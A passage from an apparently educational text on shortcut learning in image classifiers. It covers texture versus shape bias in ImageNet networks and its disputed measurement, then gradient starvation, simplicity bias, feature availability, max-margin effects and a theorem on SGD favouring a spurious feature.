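The source tag on the horse photographs was unrelated to horses, but a cue can also be part of the object itself. Elephant skin looks different from cat fur, so a classifier could recognise many elephants from a patch of skin, regardless of the animal's outline. A *texture bias* is a tendency to classify objects by surface pattern rather than shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported a strong texture bias in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). Later studies have disputed both the finding and the test used to reach it.

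### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested a belief that many researchers held at the time, that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture indicate different categories. The best-known example shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its top three answers did not include a cat.

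The full set has 1,280 images, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures. All four networks in the study had classified every one of these source pictures correctly. The networks had trained on ImageNet, and Geirhos and colleagues translated their answers into 16 everyday categories, such as cat, bottle and truck. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose from the same 16 categories. The score for a person or a network is the shape bias:

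$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_{\text{texture}}$ is the number that match the texture. The formula excludes all other answers. Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

One possible reason is that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without using much information about shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that add up evidence from small patches and cannot detect how distant parts of an object fit together. With patches only 9 pixels wide, a BagNet still had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

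The researchers then made texture useless as a cue by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. They called the new dataset Stylized-ImageNet and trained a new ResNet-50 on it. This network had a shape bias of 81%. It also withstood most kinds of image distortion better than the ordinary network, although blurring affected it more. Both networks had the same design, so the texture bias could not be a fixed property of that design.

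### Where the bias comes from

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) asked whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture. One of their tests used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter. Both letters come from the same alphabet, so naming one is no harder in principle than naming the other. Two networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and one of them needed fewer examples to do so.

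The bias therefore seemed to come from training on ImageNet, and Hermann and colleagues traced part of it to random cropping. Developers usually crop each training photograph to a randomly chosen part, which may be as small as 8% of its area, and enlarge that part to full size. The crop often cuts through an object's outline but keeps plenty of its texture. When Hermann and colleagues cropped around the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

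They also randomly distorted the colours of the training images and added blur and noise, which made texture less reliable. Combined with larger crops and longer training, these changes raised the shape bias to 62.2%. The share of cue-conflict images that the network classified by shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, and the share it classified by texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on hand-drawn sketches but fell from 76.6% to 71.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

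These figures also reveal something that the shape bias leaves out. The original network classified about 40% of the cue-conflict images by neither cue.

### Objections to the test images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the experiment. They first objected that the texture cue is not purely texture, because style transfer also carries over colours and pieces of outline. Geirhos and colleagues had also used pictures of many bottles side by side as "bottle texture", and these pictures show the shape of a bottle.

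The second objection is that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so evidence for the texture category fills the whole picture while evidence for the shape category comes from only part of it. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background. Shape-bias scores rose substantially across 86 models, although the models and the outlines of the objects were unchanged. The gain was about as large as that from training on stylised images.

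Burgert and colleagues' last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. In a later experiment, reported in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. People got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore reflect difficulty identifying the textures.

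### Removing one cue at a time

Even a perfect cue-conflict image shows only which cue a network follows when two cues disagree. In ordinary photographs the cues agree, and a network may depend heavily on a cue that it would not follow in a conflict. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

The experiment used 800 photographs in 16 categories. Cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the object's overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. A bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges, suppressed texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people classified the same pictures, this time by choosing written category names. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained after each change.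 A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and can combine information from any of them at every layer. The CLIP version learned from captioned images.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
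| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. On the full ImageNet, the network relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the 1,000 classes. Modern training, with more varied changes to the images and a longer schedule, removed much of the weakness without changing the architecture. The researchers acknowledge that some of this improvement may come from alterations in modern training that resemble the shuffling.

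The comparison between the columns is less reliable than the one between the rows, because shuffling 36 pieces may destroy more of the picture than smoothing does. Shuffling also adds straight edges that belong to no object. The human results are consistent with this, since people lost almost a quarter of their accuracy to the shuffling and about 2% to the smoothing.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features, which involve no neural network, and calculated how well these features separate the 16 categories. The measure, $J$, is the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them. The damage done by a manipulation is then

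$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. An SDI of 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as before. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to suppress texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths, and compared the results at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blurring, which suggests that they depended more on texture than on shape.

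This reverses the earlier conclusion, but the matching may not be the only reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced both manipulations. In a pilot comparison without matching, four of their five networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. Their blur also damages outlines more than the bilateral filter does. It scores 0.66 on Burgert and colleagues' index of preserved shape, while the filter scores 0.80. Some of the accuracy loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to lost texture could therefore come from damage to local shape.

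### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues criticise the shape-bias formula as well as the images. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%, although the second recognises ten times as many of each. They also object to restricting the answers to a few categories. If the right answer is "cat" and a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list makes the network's answer count as correct.

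Restricting the labels that networks can choose from makes them look more dependent on shape than they are, so the restriction does not explain the texture bias. With all of ImageNet's labels allowed, convolutional networks matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, they matched the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% without the restriction and 40% with it.

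As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS. It contains 6,000 images from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The shape images are white outlines on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object. Each cue thus appears alone. For each one, the benchmark gives a sensitivity score,

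$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all possible labels for image $i$. A correct first choice counts as 1, a correct second choice as 1/2, and so on. Dividing the texture sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities gives a texture preference. For ResNet-50 this was 0.49, or almost perfectly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

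The balance between shape and texture partly reflects the choice of categories. Kim and colleagues chose categories with a distinctive shape or texture, and they report that the preference score becomes inconsistent when less distinctive categories are included. ResNet-50's score of 0.49 shows that it can use either cue when the cue is clear, but not how much each contributes to recognising an ordinary photograph of a dog.

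Kim and colleagues' result for ResNet-50 agrees with that of Burgert and colleagues, but they criticise that study too, writing that it does not fully account for low-level texture cues and still relies on a ratio. The second criticism is weaker here than against the shape bias, because Burgert and colleagues give a separate figure for each cue. Kim and colleagues also compared networks with different training and found that Burgert and colleagues' method did not detect the expected increase in shape preference after training designed to promote shape. This result counts against the method only if such training improves the use of shape, which Doshi and colleagues give reasons to doubt.

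### Recognising the whole object

Doshi and colleagues measured shape recognition without making shape and texture conflict. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model gets credit only if it recognises both, which it cannot do from the texture inside the pieces because that is the same in each picture. Guessing among the nine categories would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

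ResNet-50 recognised both pictures in 16.7% of the pairs, and BagNets in at most 5.5%. Training on stylised images raised the shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on this score. A vision transformer trained on ordinary labels reached 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images and text, reached 77.8%. The two had similar accuracy on ImageNet. The best models, which came close to human performance, were transformers trained on images with text or on unlabelled images. A transformer architecture was evidently not enough without suitable training.

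In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers trained a linear classifier on the internal representations of 25 vision transformers to decide whether each patch of a photograph belonged to the main object or the background. When they replaced all the textures with random textures or colours, the classifier's accuracy hardly changed for several models. It fell more for most of the models trained to recognise objects from labels. The experiment shows that these transformers represent shape in a form that does not depend on texture, but it does not show that they use this information to name the object.

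In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that standard networks trained on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, still mostly followed texture in cue-conflict images. Networks also guided by a language model during training followed shape much more often. The test has the same basic design as the original, so at least some of the same objections may apply.

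The remaining disagreement is narrower than these papers' titles suggest. The original study showed that convolutional networks can learn shape. The studies broadly agree that how much a network relies on shape or texture depends on training as well as architecture, and that losing either cue affects many recent transformers less than older convolutional networks. A ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training makes little use of how an object's parts fit together. Researchers still disagree about whether the local evidence it uses instead is mostly texture or mostly local shape, and the answer depends partly on how one defines the two.

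### Is texture a shortcut?

Classifying by texture works well on i.i.d. test images, but it is a shortcut only if it also fails where the intended rule would succeed. Cue-conflict images cannot be used to test for that failure. A cat with elephant skin has no correct label, so a network that answers "elephant" shows a preference rather than making a mistake. Geirhos and colleagues told their participants that "there is no right or wrong answer".

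Sketches and stylised pictures are a better test, because people agree on what they depict. The top-five accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 92.9% on photographs to 16.4% on stylised ones. If its designers wanted it to recognise objects in any kind of picture, it had learned a shortcut. The unfamiliar look of the images may explain part of the drop, but a network trained only on stylised images still reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs, so a change of style need not lower accuracy this much.

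Relying on texture would be a legitimate solution if the designers only wanted to classify photographs like those in ImageNet. People would also choose texture for some categories. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 depended unusually little on local shape for zebras, corn and stone walls. They also found that networks for satellite and aerial photographs depended more on texture than networks for everyday objects did, which makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas.

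Bell and Wang's list of reasons for objecting to a correlation helps to distinguish texture from the source tag. The tag was irrelevant to what a horse is, but that objection doesn't apply to an elephant's skin, which is part of the elephant. The objections to texture are that it may not carry over to other kinds of picture and that people rely on it less. The first depends on where the designers want to use the classifier, and the second on how closely they want it to resemble human vision.

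The case therefore shows that a classifier can learn an unintended rule even from a sound dataset, with correct labels and typical photographs. Shape and texture both predict the label, and the loss is the same whichever cue produces the answer. The objective does not include the designers' preference for shape, so small training decisions can change which cue the classifier favours, as random cropping did, even if the developers made them only to improve accuracy.

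Texture bias is also harder to correct than a horse classifier's reliance on source tags, because deleting texture from a photograph removes useful information. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images classified 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly with its first answer, compared with 76.1% for one trained on ordinary photographs. A network trained on both kinds of image, and then again on ordinary photographs, did not have this loss and reached 76.7%.

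### A flawed proxy for the use of shape

Researchers used the shape-bias score as a proxy for how well networks use shape. It is a flawed proxy because the ratio rises when a network gets worse at recognising texture, even if it gets no better at recognising shape.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated this by storing the weights of trained networks at decreasing numerical precision, from 32 bits down to 2. Accuracy on ImageNet fell, as did sensitivity to both shape and texture on the new benchmark, but the shape preference measured with cue-conflict images rose. This preference also rose after adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image, although the new benchmark showed no increase in the use of either cue.

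The fault lay in the formula and the images, since none of these networks had trained on the shape-bias score or could affect how researchers calculated it. A developer who chose between training methods by this score alone could end up with a network that had merely become worse at recognising texture. Hermann and colleagues had reduced that risk by reporting the percentages of shape and texture matches alongside the ratio, so readers can see which of the two has changed.

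## Why does training settle on the shortcut?

The loss does not favour shape over texture when both predict the label. Which one a classifier learns to use depends largely on the path gradient descent takes from random starting weights to a low loss, and early in training the classifier learns features that are easy to extract faster than others.

### How an example loses its pull

With only two categories, one can write the label as $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ and let the classifier output a single score $f(x)$, whose sign is its answer. The *margin* of an example, $m = y f(x)$, is positive if the answer is correct and grows with the classifier's confidence. Cross-entropy then becomes the logistic loss, and each example moves the weights along its negative gradient:

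$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad -\nabla_w \ell = \sigma(-m)\; y\, \nabla_w f(x), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The term $y\,\nabla_w f(x)$ is the direction that raises the margin. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the example's update in that direction, and it equals the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.047 at a margin of 3 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. At a margin of −3, which is a confident mistake, it is about 0.95.

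Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with two features, each equal to +1 or −1. The core feature always matches the label. The shortcut feature matches it in 950 examples and has the opposite sign in the other 50, the minority group. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and both weights start at zero. At the start, each example pulls on each weight with a strength of 0.5, upward if the feature matches the label and downward if it doesn't. The total pull is 500 on the core weight and 475 − 25 = 450 on the shortcut weight, so the core weight grows slightly faster.

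The outcome changes if the shortcut feature is ten times as large, with values of +10 and −10. Its weight now receives ten times the gradient, and each unit of weight changes the margins ten times as much, so at first the shortcut changes the margins 90 times as fast as the core feature. Suppose the shortcut brings the margins to 3 in the majority and −3 in the minority before the core weight has moved much. The 950 majority examples now pull with a combined strength of about 45, and the 50 minority examples with about 48. These pulls nearly cancel on the shortcut weight, so it stops growing. They still add up on the core weight, but the total is about 93, less than a fifth of the original 500.

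The classifier is still learning the core feature, but more slowly, and half of the remaining pull comes from the 50 examples that contradict the shortcut. Without such examples, the pull would keep shrinking as the shortcut weight grew. When there are some, the result depends largely on whether the classifier fits them by learning the core feature or in some other way, such as memorising them.

### Gradient starvation

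*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* and described it as frequent features preventing a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gave a formal definition and a proof.

The proof concerns very wide networks, whose weights move so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of them. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In this regime, one can split what the network is able to learn into separate features. Each feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$, which depends on the data and the initial network, and the trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

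$$\frac{\mathrm{d} z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that making feature $i$ stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature $j$. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one if they overlap slightly in the examples where they occur.

They also demonstrated the effect with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

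The evidence from images is less direct. One test used handwritten digits coloured red or green so that colour usually matched the label. After ordinary training, a network classified only 23.7% of test images correctly when the relation between colour and label was reversed. But colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images, while the digit's shape could predict it at most 75% of the time, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Even a network that had learned both features perfectly would have classified more training images correctly by using colour than by using shape.

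CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is a better case because hair colour is visible in the picture. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair on 162,000 faces, of which only 0.85% were blond men. Accuracy was 94.6% on average but 40.4% on the worst group. Either gradient starvation or the shortage of blond men could explain this gap. However, a penalty on large outputs, which the theory recommends, more than doubled worst-group accuracy without adding any photographs.

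Gradient starvation isn't always harmful. If the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, the strongest features work there too, and Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that neglecting the weaker ones protects a network from overfitting.

### Predictivity and availability

*Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The two are hard to separate in ordinary datasets, so researchers have built artificial data in which they can set each one independently.

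Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained a five-layer network on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half contained a hard feature based on exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true and which no linear layer can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the easy feature's match rate between 50% and 100%. They measured the network's reliance on each feature with test strings in which the other carried no information. The network already relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the hard feature.

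They also made pictures in which shape, texture or colour could predict the label. Before training, a linear classifier could read colour most accurately from the network's internal activity, followed by shape and then texture. When two features predicted the label equally well, training favoured whichever came earlier in that order. Sometimes the other feature became harder to read than in the untrained network. Three features are a small sample, but the result suggests that the choice is partly settled before training begins. Shape came ahead of texture here, unlike in the cue-conflict tests of ImageNet networks, so the order also depends on the images.

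Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied availability as a quantity. For each example they drew two numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature, from normal distributions whose means were $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. A larger $\mu$ makes a feature more predictive. They then placed both numbers in a 100-dimensional input,

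$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions and a larger $\alpha$ makes a feature more available. Some reliance on the shortcut is justified in such data because it does carry information. The researchers therefore calculated the statistically best classifier and counted only the reliance beyond that as shortcut bias.

When both features predicted the label with 90% accuracy, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and deeper networks showed a larger bias. Linear models showed little bias. A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives the same contrast. With ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

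$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c$$

so availability can make up for low predictivity. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. The analysis relies on several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. It therefore supports the direction of the bias more than its size.

The bias also appeared in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. When the circle was larger, a ResNet-18 relied on it too much, even if the square was more predictive. In photographs of birds on land or water, making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background. So a background may become a shortcut partly because it fills so much of the picture.

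Availability is harder to measure in data that wasn't designed for measuring it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes an experiment in which a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label increased. A high score on that measure may therefore partly reflect predictivity.

### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training methods to find simple functions. Researchers had used it to explain why large networks generalise well, but *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found that it can make a network ignore good features completely.

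They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. A single threshold on a linear feature separates the classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so a network needs several thresholds. One dataset had 50 coordinates that each predicted the label perfectly, one linear and 49 with five slabs. When the researchers shuffled the linear coordinate's values between examples after training, performance fell to chance, while shuffling all 49 others had no effect. Yet networks trained without the linear coordinate used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

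The same happened with pictures in which a handwritten zero always appeared with a photograph of a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the vehicles alone could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

In one experiment, the simple feature was also less predictive than the others. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear coordinate so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, while each of the other coordinates, now with seven slabs, still predicted all of them. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and their accuracy fell to about 50% when the linear coordinate was shuffled. An extensive search over training settings did not help. The networks scored at least 98.4% on the training data, so they must have fitted most of the examples that the linear coordinate could not explain, but without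 learning a slab feature that would have worked on new examples.

Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained on a simpler version of the data, gives the linear coordinate far more weight than a 3-slab coordinate. Their proof uses the hinge loss, whose slope is constant until an example's margin reaches a set value and zero after that. The bias therefore does not depend on the gradually shrinking slope of the logistic loss.

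It is unclear how far these results extend to natural images, because there is no agreed way to list the features of a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data for this reason. The choice of optimiser may also affect the bias. In experiments on binary data reported in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relied heavily on a simple spurious feature. Networks trained with Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight, made more use of the complex core feature. Shah and colleagues found the bias with several optimisers on their data, so changing the optimiser does not reliably remove it.

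### The preference for large margins

Some shortcuts are learned because they add information about the label. In the pneumonia data, the X-ray alone did not determine every diagnosis, so a classifier could reach a lower loss by using the hospital as well. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a more puzzling case, in which the core feature completely determines the label and a classifier can drive the loss to zero with that feature alone.

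Their test case is a linear classifier with 300 inputs:

$$x = [\,B z,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

The first input is a shortcut $z$ multiplied by $B = 10$, where $z$ equals the label in 90% of training examples. The second is the label itself, a perfect core feature. The other 298 inputs, $\delta$, are random noise. Puli and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its test accuracy was still worse than chance after 50,000 passes over the training data, when the training loss was about one billionth.

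If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, continued gradient descent on the logistic loss is known to turn its weights towards the *max-margin* solution. This is the smallest set of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The classifier needs a weight of 1 to reach that margin with the core feature alone. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 is enough for the examples it fits. That weight adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares, compared with 1 for the core feature.

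The shortcut gives the wrong answer for the remaining tenth of the examples, the minority group, but the classifier can correct these using the noise inputs. Each example has its own random pattern of 298 noise values, and weights that match a minority example's pattern raise its margin. With $d$ noise inputs, this gain grows in proportion to $d$, while the disturbance to other examples grows only as $\sqrt{d}$. When $d is large enough, using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights than using the core feature. The memorised patterns do not recur in new examples, so test accuracy was about 30% in the minority group, compared with about 90% in the majority.

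Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the minority makes up less than a tenth of the data, the noise has enough dimensions and $B$ is large enough. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples. Neural networks trained on the same kind of data also did worse than chance on the test.

They argue that simplicity bias cannot explain this result, because both features are linear and because it describes early training without explaining why the classifier doesn't learn the better feature later. They also show that their data violate an assumption behind the gradient starvation proof. Even so, the explanations overlap. The factor $B$ makes the shortcut more available, in Hermann and colleagues' sense, and the shortcut grows early, so most of the gradient then comes from the minority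 examples. The margin argument adds a reason why that gradient does not necessarily teach the classifier the core feature.

Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, which seems to conflict with the results above. Their inputs contained only the two features, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorise exceptions. The two classes also overlapped, so the model could not drive the loss to zero. These differences in the data probably explain the different results.

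### A theorem about XOR

The proofs so far cover linear models, very wide networks that behave almost linearly, or the first steps of training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a nonlinear network through a complete training run. Each input has $d$ coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and the label is

$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

so it is +1 exactly when the first two coordinates differ. This is XOR, and neither coordinate says anything about the label on its own. The third coordinate, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label with probability $1 - \lambda$ and has the opposite sign with probability $\lambda$, which is therefore the minority share. All other coordinates are noise. The rule "answer $x_3$" classifies every majority example correctly and every minority example wrongly.

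The network has one hidden layer of $p$ ReLU neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x)$$

SGD trains both layers with the logistic loss and draws new examples at every step. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide each neuron's input weights into a signal part that helps compute XOR, a shortcut part (the weight on $x_3$), and parts that help with neither, then track the size of each.

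**Phase I.** All margins start near zero, so all examples contribute about equally to the gradient. Within a few steps, each neuron's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as its output weight $a_j$ and then grows exponentially. The signal part can grow by a similar factor per step, but it also receives a constant push that is smaller than the shortcut's by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. The shortcut correlates directly with the label, so almost every example contributes to its growth. The signal's growth depends on examples in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ decide whether a neuron is active, and these are rare when many noise coordinates also affect the neuron. By the end of this phase, the signal has not yet been suppressed, but it is so much weaker than the shortcut that the network outputs $x_3$ for almost every input.

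**Phase II.** This phase takes up most of the training. The margins are now close to some value $\gamma$ for majority examples and $-\gamma$ for minority examples. With learning rate $\eta$, the shortcut weight changes at each step by approximately

$$\Delta w_{\text{shortcut}} \approx \eta\, w_{\text{shortcut}}\,\big(1 - \lambda - \sigma(\gamma)\big)$$

The bracket has the same balance as the example with 1,000 data points. A share $1-\lambda$ of the data pulls the weight up with strength $\sigma(-\gamma)$, and a share $\lambda$ pulls it down with strength $\sigma(\gamma)$. As $\gamma$ rises, the shortcut grows more slowly. The bound on the signal's growth also shrinks, in proportion to $e^{-\gamma}$, so the signal remains small.

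The theorem describes the network after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps. With a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ grows,

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{majority}} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{minority}} \le d^{-C}$$

for a large constant $C$. Majority accuracy therefore tends to 1 and minority accuracy tends to 0. Earlier work had shown that a network of this kind can learn XOR in about this many steps when there is no shortcut. The shortcut thus makes the network fail with an amount of training that would otherwise have been enough.

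The proof assumes that the minority share $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the dimension $d$ grows. Although $1/\log d$ falls slowly, from 0.22 at $d = 100$ to 0.07 at $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, the condition describes a limit and doesn't set a threshold for any particular $d$. Only Phase II needs this assumption. If $\lambda$ stayed constant, $\sigma(\gamma)$ would eventually reach $1-\lambda$ and the shortcut would stop growing. The theorem also describes the network at only one point in training, so it doesn't rule out later improvement.

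### When the minority share stays constant

LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network does improve later if the minority share is constant and large enough. In their simulations of networks with ten neurons and 100 input coordinates, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. In related simulations with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly but kept the shortcut, with some neurons still responding to $x_3$ while others computed XOR.

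*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) had already found such separate groups of neurons in experiments. It also found that a simpler or more strongly correlated shortcut slows learning of the core feature, and that this delay lowers performance when data is limited.

For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have a proof only for a simplified model of one neuron. In this model, the shortcut settles where the majority margin is $\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, and the signal then grows exponentially at the rate

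$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*$$

The rate is 0.28 for a minority share of 5% and 0.014 for a share of 0.1%, so the signal takes about 20 times as long to grow by the same factor at the smaller share. Under these assumptions, the network eventually learns the core feature even from rare exceptions, but training may end before then.

The eventual recovery may also depend on the supply of new examples. A network that never sees the same example twice cannot lower its loss by memorising the minority examples. Most classifiers train on the same dataset many times, and they may then fit those examples using noise, as in the experiment by Puli and colleagues. The minority's influence on training would fade before the classifier had learned the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that analysing reused data or deeper networks would require different mathematical techniques. Their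 model also has only one core feature and one shortcut, whereas a photograph may contain many of each.

### Selection without a search for loopholes

Some of these papers describe networks as if they had motives. Hermann and Lampinen call them "lazy". Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves, and write that once a network has learned to follow the arrows, it has "no incentive" to learn chess. In the equations, "no incentive" corresponds to a small value of $\sigma(-m)$. The training code calculates that number and changes the weights accordingly. The network does not need to represent the loss, predict how an update will affect it or compare possible rules.

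Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier consisting of 300 numbers that multiply 300 inputs, so it cannot plan or represent its objective. It still learned to depend on the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

Some of the experiments would also have turned out differently if training had searched for the highest score. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained settled on a feature that predicted 95% of the labels, although other features predicted all of them, and this lowered their accuracy even on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small local steps, and the rule it reaches first can prevent it from reaching a better one.

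These results do not show that every trained network lacks a representation of its loss, because the proofs concern small or simplified models. They also do not identify the shortcut in a real dataset in advance. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features in real data are usually the simple ones. The pneumonia study is consistent with the related idea of availability, because most parts of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, but it did not measure whether a network could extract that cue more easily than the signs of disease.

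## Does the fault lie in the loss, the data or the learner?

The explanations so far concern the path that training takes. In some datasets, however, the rule with the lowest possible loss uses the shortcut, regardless of that path. In others, the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer on every example.

To tell these situations apart, let the proxy be $R_P$, the expected loss on the training distribution $P$, and let the goal be $R_Q$, the expected loss under the conditions $Q$ that the designers care about. In $Q$, every input comes with the answer the designers would want. Proxy failure means that $R_P$ is low but $R_Q$ is high. Training lowers an estimate of $R_P$ and never calculates $R_Q$.

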